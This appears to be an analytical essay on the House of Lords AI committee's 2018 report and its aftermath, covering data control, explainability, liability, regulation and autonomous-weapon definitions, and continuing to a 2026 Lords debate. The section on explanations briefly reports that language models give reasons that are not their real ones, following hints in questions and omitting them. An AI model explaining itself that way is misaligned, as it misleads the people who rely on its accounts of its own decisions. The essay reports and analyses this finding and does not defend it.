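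In paragraph 62, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence said it had first thought in terms of data ownership but now considered data control "a more appropriate concept". It cited both panels, including Frederike Kaltheuner of Privacy International, and quoted Thereaux's phone call. This is probably the inquiry's clearest case of witnesses changing the members' minds. This change did not settle who should profit from data, on which the witnesses disagreed much more.

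The CBI, which represents British businesses, denied that data monopolies existed. It argued that data "is not a finite resource", so a company that uses a dataset commercially does not prevent others from using it for social purposes. It also said that raw data had no intrinsic value until somebody with expertise processed it, and that companies that paid to build datasets had a right to a return. Many people can use the same data at once, but a company with the only copy of a dataset can still refuse to share it.

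The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued more convincingly that customers who give their data to one company can also give it to another. The GDPR's new right to data portability, which lets people take their data when they change services, would make this easier, and Wachter expected it to help competition. But a new company needs a great deal of data at once, and people switch one at a time. Bunz doubted that portability alone would be enough.

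Mike Lynch, a British software entrepreneur, thought that in machine learning "data is everything". A company with more data can make a better product, which attracts more customers, who supply more data. He was scathing about giving public data away, and warned that if the NHS handed its records to AI companies for nothing, they could hold it "to ransom" when they sold the finished systems back. He wanted the government to treat such data as strategic and to insist on "favoured nation pricing", meaning that the NHS would pay no more than a supplier's best-treated customer.

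The committee cited Lynch in the discussion leading up to its recommendations, and his concern about the value of data helped to shape them. It supported opening public data to AI developers, but with regard to the data's "potential commercial value". It also wanted guidance to help public bodies estimate what their data was worth before they negotiated, and powers for the ICO to review major agreements before public bodies made them. The proposed power corresponds to the gap that Denham had described in the Royal Free case, though the committee did not cite her for it. Ministers had not answered the members' questions about the value of data.

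The Hall-Pesenti Review proposed data trusts, which are agreed frameworks for organisations to share data fairly and securely. Some written evidence used the term for a more democratic arrangement, in which people would choose to join a trust and have a say in how it was run. In paragraph 81 the committee seems to have attributed this second idea to the review by mistake, because its footnote cites submissions from University College London and two other witnesses. In the next paragraph the committee objected that people would have no voice under the government's plans, and recommended consultation or personal data representatives. The government paid for pilots with the Open Data Institute in 2018 and 2019, but data trusts have not become a usual way of sharing data in Britain.

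IBM had argued that the competition authorities could deal with dominant companies after problems arose. Denham said that data protection law could not stop a company from buying another to get its data, and that competition authorities also had a role. The Bishop of Oxford complained that he got no "real sense of urgency" from her panel. The committee urged the government and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to review the big technology companies' use of data "proactively", which was closer to Denham's position than to IBM's. In 2019, an expert panel appointed by the government recommended a new regulator for digital markets, and a 2024 Act gave the CMA power to set rules for the most powerful companies. The CMA designated Google's search business under that Act in October 2025. The committee was among many who had called for action of this kind.

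The assumption that the companies with the most consumer data would lead in AI has proved less accurate. Bunz said that the contest in language processing was "nearly decided" in favour of Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM. OpenAI and Anthropic have since become two of the leading companies in that field without owning a search engine or a social network, because they could train their models largely on text from the public web. They also needed enormous amounts of computing power, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google provided much of the money for it. The concentration of power that worried the committee was real, but data was only part of the reason for it.

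### How much an AI system must explain

Wooldridge told the first session that getting AI systems to give reasons for their decisions was one of the defining challenges of the field, if not the defining one. This was hardest with deep neural networks, which have many layers. The committee called the general problem "intelligibility" and divided it into technical transparency and explainability. Technical transparency means that experts can inspect how a system was built, for example by reading its source code. Explainability means that a system can give the information and logic behind a decision.

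NVIDIA, which makes the chips that run much of the world's AI, saw little new in the problem of systems that cannot be explained. Its witness Timothy Lanfear said that people already use systems every day that nobody can understand as a whole, and that engineers can break them into parts and test those. The company added in writing that machine learning programs are often shorter than ordinary software and in some ways easier to inspect. This is true of the code, but a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers it learned in training, which nobody wrote and which do not divide neatly into parts with separate functions.

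Robert Fisher and six colleagues at the University of Edinburgh accepted that the decisions of deep learning systems were "completely unintelligible". They proposed to license critical systems that passed a set of standardised tests, regardless of how the systems worked internally. Regulators treat medicines in much the same way when nobody fully understands how a drug works. But tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include, and a road or a hospital ward can produce endless others. Noel Sharkey made the same point about weapons, telling members that there was no known way to prove mathematically how a neural network would behave, and that a conflict zone could produce endless surprises.

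Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, considered when a system's decisions should have to be explained. People can sometimes explain how a system will reach its decisions before anyone uses it, but in other cases they can only find out afterwards, by testing how it performs in the same circumstances. Reed thought it could be acceptable to do without advance explanations where society gained a lot and those who lost out could be compensated. He argued that requiring them everywhere would limit systems that learn from their mistakes. Where fundamental rights were at risk, however, he thought the law should insist on transparency.

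Article 22 of the GDPR lets people ask for a human to intervene in an automated decision, give their own view and contest the decision. The word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's non-binding preamble. Several witnesses overstated the article by saying that it already gave people a "right to an explanation", and the committee repeated the claim. Wachter, who had written about this supposed right, told members that the government's Data Protection Bill improved on Article 22. The Bill would require organisations to tell people about automated decisions and let people ask for a new decision not made by an algorithm. If a system was too opaque to explain, she suggested audits or certification instead.

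Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, found a larger gap. The protections covered only significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but few highly significant decisions are fully automated. For instance, software may flag a child as possibly at risk of abuse and leave the decision to a person. He preferred a 2016 French law that also covers public decisions in which an algorithm plays only a part. The committee said it was concerned about the gap, but its recommendations on intelligibility did not include a change to the Bill.

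The committee's main conclusions on the subject are hard to reconcile. In paragraph 99 it accepted that full technical transparency was difficult, "and possibly even impossible", for some systems, and often unhelpful. But it said regulators should be able to demand transparency where safety was critical, even if that made the AI less powerful or accurate. In paragraph 105 it said that nobody should deploy a system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation for the decisions it will take". It added that this might mean delaying the use of deep neural networks.

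The two paragraphs can be reconciled, because a system might usefully explain a decision even if nobody can follow all its workings. For example, a bank could tell a customer that she would have got the loan with a higher income. But if nobody can trace how the system works, it is hard to check that such an explanation is true, let alone complete. The words "it will take" also seem to require an explanation in advance, although Reed had warned against a general rule of that kind. The committee had just written that different audiences need different explanations, so it needed to say how to judge whether an explanation was "satisfactory", but it did not.

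Paragraph 105, read literally, might have kept the Moorfields system out of hospitals. The system used one neural network to map the tissues in the eye and a second to recommend treatment based on that map. A doctor could look at the map but could not get a full account of how either network reached its result. Elsewhere the committee wanted the NHS to use more AI of this sort, and it did not discuss how many patients might go untreated while developers worked on better explanations.

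The government did not adopt the rule. In its June 2018 reply, it warned that too much emphasis on transparency could put people off using AI, and that transparency was sometimes too difficult to achieve with deep learning. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute published guidance on explaining AI decisions in 2020, but this followed a recommendation in the Hall-Pesenti Review and was not binding.

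The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 in British law. It lets organisations make significant decisions by machine in more circumstances than before, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, challenge the result and have a human intervene. The safeguards still apply only to solely automated decisions, which the Act defines as those with no meaningful human involvement. An organisation would therefore still have these duties if an official approved every output without looking at it. But, as Veale feared, the safeguards do not cover a decision that a social worker makes after seriously considering a warning from software.

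Bunz expected that within a few years people would no longer accept black-box AI. Instead they took up language models, which are far larger and harder to understand than the networks of 2017. These models will give reasons for an answer, but the reasons are not always the real ones. When researchers put hints in questions, models often followed the hint and left it out of their explanation. Researchers can now identify many of the concepts that a model represents internally and trace parts of how it reaches some answers. In late 2026 they still cannot fully explain how a large model reaches a decision, so the committee's rule, taken literally, would keep such models out of lending, diagnosis and any other use that could substantially affect someone's life.

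## Regulation, ethical principles and autonomous weapons

Someone would have to enforce the committee's rule on explanations, but many of its witnesses advised against a new law on AI, at least for now.

### Whether AI needed its own law

At the first session the Bishop of Oxford asked whether the ethical problems of AI called for regulation. Michael Wooldridge thought it made sense to look at particular areas such as healthcare and data protection, "but not a general AI law", and Nick Bostrom agreed. Wooldridge also doubted that AI needed its own ethical guidelines, because existing codes of conduct for computer scientists covered most of the problems.

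A week later the members questioned three lawyers. Chris Reed said the biggest risk was regulating too early. He could think of only one successful law made in advance of a technology, the European Union's directive on electronic commerce, and it had mostly made it easier for people to do what they were already doing. He thought the law should govern activities, not algorithms. Financial regulators already control how a bank uses algorithms because they control the bank. A law on algorithms in general would also cover his smart fridge, which he could turn off if he disliked the meals it planned. He would make the rules stricter where the risk was greater, as the law already does by regulating financial markets heavily and eBay lightly.

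Jeremy Barnett, a barrister, wanted a single regulator for all algorithms, which could be strict about financial trading and lenient about education. He described Knight Capital, an American firm whose automated trading system lost $450 million in half an hour. Existing law could deal with that, he said, because investigators had traced the loss to poor testing. He worried more about many such systems trading with each other, with results nobody could predict. Karen Yeung, a law professor at King's College London, pointed out that general laws already applied to AI, but she thought companies like Facebook were releasing systems with profound social effects that nobody governed.

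Engineers took a middle position. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that standards mattered more than regulation. He proposed that professional bodies turn ethical principles into technical standards, and that the law make some of these compulsory where a failure could cause serious harm. A driverless car, for example, would need something like an aircraft's flight recorder for accident investigators to read. Konstantinos Karachalios, who ran the standards arm of the engineers' association IEEE, argued that regulation could help a technology to spread, because people avoid what they do not trust. He conceded to Viscount Ridley that bad regulation would hinder it. Asked for one recommendation, Winfield proposed an AI watchdog.

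The written evidence was just as divided. The Law Society saw "no obvious reason" for more legislation, and the law firm Kemp Little warned that detailed rules could be out of date almost as soon as Parliament passed them. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics, which Noel Sharkey co-directed, wanted immediate action to stop algorithms from perpetuating injustice. Joseph Reger of Fujitsu told members that AI needed no regulation "because it is a competitive race". His argument concerned national advantage and did not address whether anyone would be harmed. A few questions later, he said that liability needed a new definition "very soon".

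The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence concluded that AI-specific regulation was "not appropriate at this stage". It said existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors, with enough money and powers to do so. The committee called several arguments against an AI law "persuasive", and cited Reed, Wooldridge and Jerry Fishenden, a visiting professor at Surrey, who observed that companies could escape such a law by no longer calling their products AI. It also complained that few witnesses had said what specific regulation they wanted.

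That complaint was fair, and Reed's argument worked well for the AI of 2017, which mostly came inside a product or service that a regulator already oversaw. The argument is weaker for a language model that one company sells to banks, schools and hospitals. Each regulator can govern how its own sector uses the model, but none is responsible for how the company builds it.

### Liability when a system causes harm

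Lord Levene, a former chairman of the insurance market Lloyd's, asked whether existing law was adequate for cases where an AI system injured someone. Under the law of negligence, people normally have to pay only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. Yeung pointed out that a system that keeps learning may do something its developer could not have foreseen. The developer would not then be liable, nobody could sue the software, and the injured person might get no compensation.

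Reed replied that the courts would always find an answer, because some person is always using the algorithm. He admitted that this could be slow and "horribly expensive", since the victim might need technical evidence from designers in another country. For driverless cars, he pointed to a simple solution in a recent bill, under which the insurer pays the victim and then argues about fault with the manufacturer. Parliament passed a rule of this kind in July 2018. Yeung also expected the courts to decide somehow, but she argued that people would get hurt, and companies would be left guessing, before anyone knew what the courts would say.

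Barnett had co-written what he called a "rather mischievous" paper, which suggested that an algorithm could stand trial as a company can. When Lord Swinfen asked how a court would punish a defendant that had no money to pay a fine and could not go to jail, Barnett proposed turning the algorithm off.

The committee said it was unclear whether the law needed new mechanisms, and recommended that the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, find out "as soon as possible". Yeung had asked for this at the end of her session. Her evidence helped to shape the recommendation, as the committee cited her on the gap in the law in the discussion leading up to it.

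The Law Commission worked first on self-driving vehicles. Its proposals led to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which makes the company behind a self-driving system, rather than the person in the driver's seat, answerable for how it drives. In July 2025 the commission published a discussion paper on AI and the law more generally. The paper described the gap that Yeung had identified and discussed giving AI systems legal personality, as Barnett had suggested, but it made no proposals for reform.

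### The AI Code and the common good

For the short term, the committee proposed an ethical code that organisations in every sector could adopt. It suggested five principles:

1. Developers should build AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity.
2. AI should be intelligible and fair.
3. Nobody should use AI to diminish the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities.
4. All citizens have the right to an education that lets them flourish mentally, emotionally and economically alongside AI.
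5. AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government had announced in November 2017, was to turn these into a full code. The committee thought the code could later become the basis for legislation if necessary.

The first principle resembles a proposal from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Ridley read out the institute's suggestion that the government commit itself to AI research "for the common good", which would show British leadership. He compared this with the Warnock report of 1984, in which a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed ethical rules for fertility treatment and embryo research. Parliament later set up a regulator on that basis. Ridley suggested that researchers would come to a country that had already settled the ethical questions, and asked whether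 Britain could "steal a march" in AI the same way.

Bostrom replied "Not exactly", because nobody could work out all the ethics of AI in advance. But he thought Britain could "occupy the moral high ground", which would help it recruit, since many leading researchers wanted to work for responsible employers. He said that perhaps he should declare a conflict of interest, as his own field would benefit.

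The committee credited the institute by name for its warning about spear phishing, but presented the five principles as its own. The shared phrase does not prove that the institute inspired the principle. "Common good" was a familiar expression in the field by 2017, and the last of the Asilomar principles, which many AI researchers signed that year, was called "Common Good". The two proposals also differ. The institute wanted a commitment from the government, and Bostrom was thinking partly of a distant future with far more capable machines. The committee's principle applied to everyone developing AI at the time, but it ruled out very little because it did not say who decides what the common good is.

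The Warnock model also influenced the government. Matt Hancock, the digital minister, cited the fertility regulator as an example for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, but said the centre would not regulate. The committee noticed the contradiction and warned ministers against creating a regulator unintentionally. The centre never received statutory powers and eventually became a unit within a government department.

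### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The fifth principle, taken literally, would forbid any weapon that decides by itself to kill someone, but the committee asked for much less than such a ban.

At the session on 28 November 2017, Alvin Wilby of Thales and Noel Sharkey appeared with Kitty McKendrick, an army major on placement at the think tank Chatham House, and Mike Stone, a former chief digital and information officer at the Ministry of Defence. None of them objected to AI in logistics or planning. Sharkey said he opposed autonomy only in selecting targets and applying violent force.

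They disagreed about which weapons already did this. Wilby named the Israeli Harpy drone, which circles over an area and chooses a radar to attack. Sharkey said the Harpy was not AI at all, because it only compares a radar signal with a database and dives at the source if the signal is not friendly. Stone knew of one entirely autonomous British system, the missiles that defend Type 45 destroyers, which have to react faster than a person can think.

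The Ministry of Defence published its own definition of autonomous systems in September 2017. An *automated* system follows a set of rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An *autonomous* system can understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose its own course of action without depending on human oversight. The table compares this definition with five of the eight foreign definitions the committee printed, using the example of a weapon that searches an area and attacks whatever matches a stored description.

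| Country | What makes a weapon autonomous | Would it cover such a weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | It understands higher-level intent and can act without human oversight | No |
| United States | Once switched on, it selects and engages targets without further human action | Yes |
| Norway | It searches for, identifies and attacks targets with no operator intervening | Yes |
| Netherlands | It selects and attacks targets that match set characteristics, and nobody can stop the attack | Yes, if nobody could call it off |
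| France | It has no link at all to the military chain of command | Only if it had no such link |
| Italy | It adapts and decides from its own learning, entirely beyond human control | Probably not |

The difference mattered because the government had promised that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Under its own definition, it could keep that promise while building weapons that the Americans would call autonomous. Sharkey called the definition "science fiction" and "out of step with the rest of the planet", and complained that ministers used the promise as a reason not to support a ban.

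The committee agreed that Britain's definition of autonomous weapons was "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. It said this limited Britain's part in the international talks on such weapons and made a common definition harder to reach. It recommended that a panel of military and AI experts bring the wording into line with other countries' within eight months. Sharkey's influence is clear, since the committee used his phrase and took all the foreign definitions from his written evidence. He was also a campaigner for a ban. The contrast was less sharp than the committee made it sound, because the French and Italian definitions would also exclude most weapons that anyone was likely to build, although they do so by requiring an absence of human control rather than machine understanding.

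The committee took no position on a ban. Stone opposed one. Wilby pointed out that the existing ban on blinding lasers was workable because an inspector can tell whether a weapon contains a laser, but that there is no comparable test for AI. McKendrick preferred to apply existing humanitarian law and review new weapons earlier. Sharkey wanted Britain to join the 22 countries that supported a ban or, failing that, to say exactly what it meant by human control.

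The government replied in June 2018 that it had no plans to change its definition. In December 2023 another Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, was surprised to find that the government no longer had a working definition of an autonomous weapon. The committee asked it to adopt one, but the government declined. Since 2022 its policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, without specifying how much.

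The problem that has since become most urgent is whether people can properly check a machine's decisions, and a definition would not have settled it. Sharkey told the committee that people who supervise a machine tend to trust it once it has been right a few times, which psychologists call automation bias. He also mentioned the American Patriot missile system, which gave its operators about six seconds to veto an attack. In June 2026 Baroness Antrobus told the Lords about an American strike that hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people. The American forces were using Maven, a targeting system that she said was making 1,000 decisions an hour, too many for anyone to check whether the school was a legitimate target. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, and the maker of the software denies that it was at fault. If she is right, people were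 formally in charge throughout, and the system would have counted as autonomous under few of the definitions in the table.

### The government's reply, the 2018 debate and the 2020 follow-up

The government objected less to the rest of the report. In its June 2018 response, it agreed that a general law on AI would be inappropriate at that stage and that existing regulators should lead. This was already its policy, so its agreement is weak evidence that the committee had persuaded it. In the same month, it named the heads of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and of the AI Council, an advisory body, and made Demis Hassabis of DeepMind an adviser to its new Office for AI.

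The Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018, on a motion to "take note" of it. Such a motion lets members speak but not vote on the recommendations, so the government did not have to defend its refusals in a division. By then, the eight months the committee had allowed for a new definition of autonomous weapons were almost over.

Two years later the House of Lords Liaison Committee questioned ministers and experts on the subject again, which was close to what Lord Clement-Jones had asked for in 2018. In *No Room for Complacency*, published in December 2020, the Committee still thought that a single law across all sectors could not deal with the problems of AI, but it wanted training in AI for regulators' staff, national standards for the ethical use of AI, and a cabinet committee to co-ordinate policy. It also said that the government's efforts on retraining did not match the scale of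 the need, and it repeated the request for a new definition of autonomous weapons.

In a white paper of March 2023, the government gave regulators five principles of its own: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest decisions. These overlap with the committee's second principle but not much with its other four. Regulators had no legal duty to follow the government's principles.

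### From the proposed summit to Bletchley Park

The committee also wanted Britain to lead internationally. It recommended a global summit in London by the end of 2019, where governments, companies, academics and civil society would agree on a common framework for the ethical development and use of AI. The government did not hold the summit.

In November 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of AI. Britain had brought rival powers together much as the committee had hoped, but four years later than it had wanted. The committee had also wanted norms for AI in general, with civil society on as equal a footing as possible. The summit was mainly about the most advanced models and the catastrophic harm they might do, and campaign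 groups complained that they had little part in it. The governments' fears were closer to those the committee had set aside in 2018 than to the everyday harms it had put first.

Sunak also announced an AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. It has probably done more for Britain's standing in AI governance than any ethical code, and the committee recommended nothing like it.

### The debate of June 2026 and the present law

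Lord Holmes of Richmond had endorsed the conclusion that an AI law was not appropriate "at this stage". By 2023 he had changed his mind and introduced a private member's bill to create an AI authority, but the bill did not become law. On 4 June 2026 he opened a one-hour debate on the case for a bill covering all sectors. According to Hansard (2026), he said that employers' AI systems were rejecting young job applicants without their knowledge, and that the applicants would have little redress even if they knew. He wanted a law based on principles, with a responsible AI officer in each business and labels to protect creative work. Clement-Jones supported him and said that 89% of the public wanted an independent AI regulator.

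Others had doubts. Lord Young of Acton argued that more red tape would help big companies that could afford compliance departments and hurt their smaller rivals. Lord Harper opposed a single regulator but would support a short law requiring existing ones to follow a set of principles. Baroness Harding wanted a commission like Warnock's before any legislation. She had recommended the same model to the committee in written evidence in 2017, and now said that individual regulators could not settle the moral questions alone.

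At the time of that debate, the United Kingdom had no general law on AI. People harmed by AI rely on laws about data protection, discrimination, online safety and consumer products, and on the rules for self-driving vehicles. No statute requires a company to have a powerful model tested before releasing it. The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Lord Tarassenko warned that a future government could close the institute overnight because it is only a unit of a government department. Baroness Alexander asked whether Britain would make such testing compulsory, as she said the United States had just done, but the American order described its scheme as voluntary.

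The Labour government had promised in 2024 to put binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. When Harper asked why it had dropped its plan to legislate, the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, because it has many uses and regulators understand their own sectors. Ministers had written to 19 regulators in January asking for their plans, and a coming bill would let companies test new products under relaxed rules. Her answer is a reasonable argument against the bill that Holmes wanted, and Reed had argued much the same in 2017. But it does not explain why the government gave up the 2024 promise, which concerned how companies develop the most powerful models, not how each sector uses them.

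Holmes then asked what would happen in a field with no competent regulator, and how citizens could expect consistent treatment when they came across AI in schools, hospitals and the tax system. Lloyd said consistency was not always the most important aim, and that each regulator was well placed to weigh AI against its other duties. She did not say who would act where there was no regulator.
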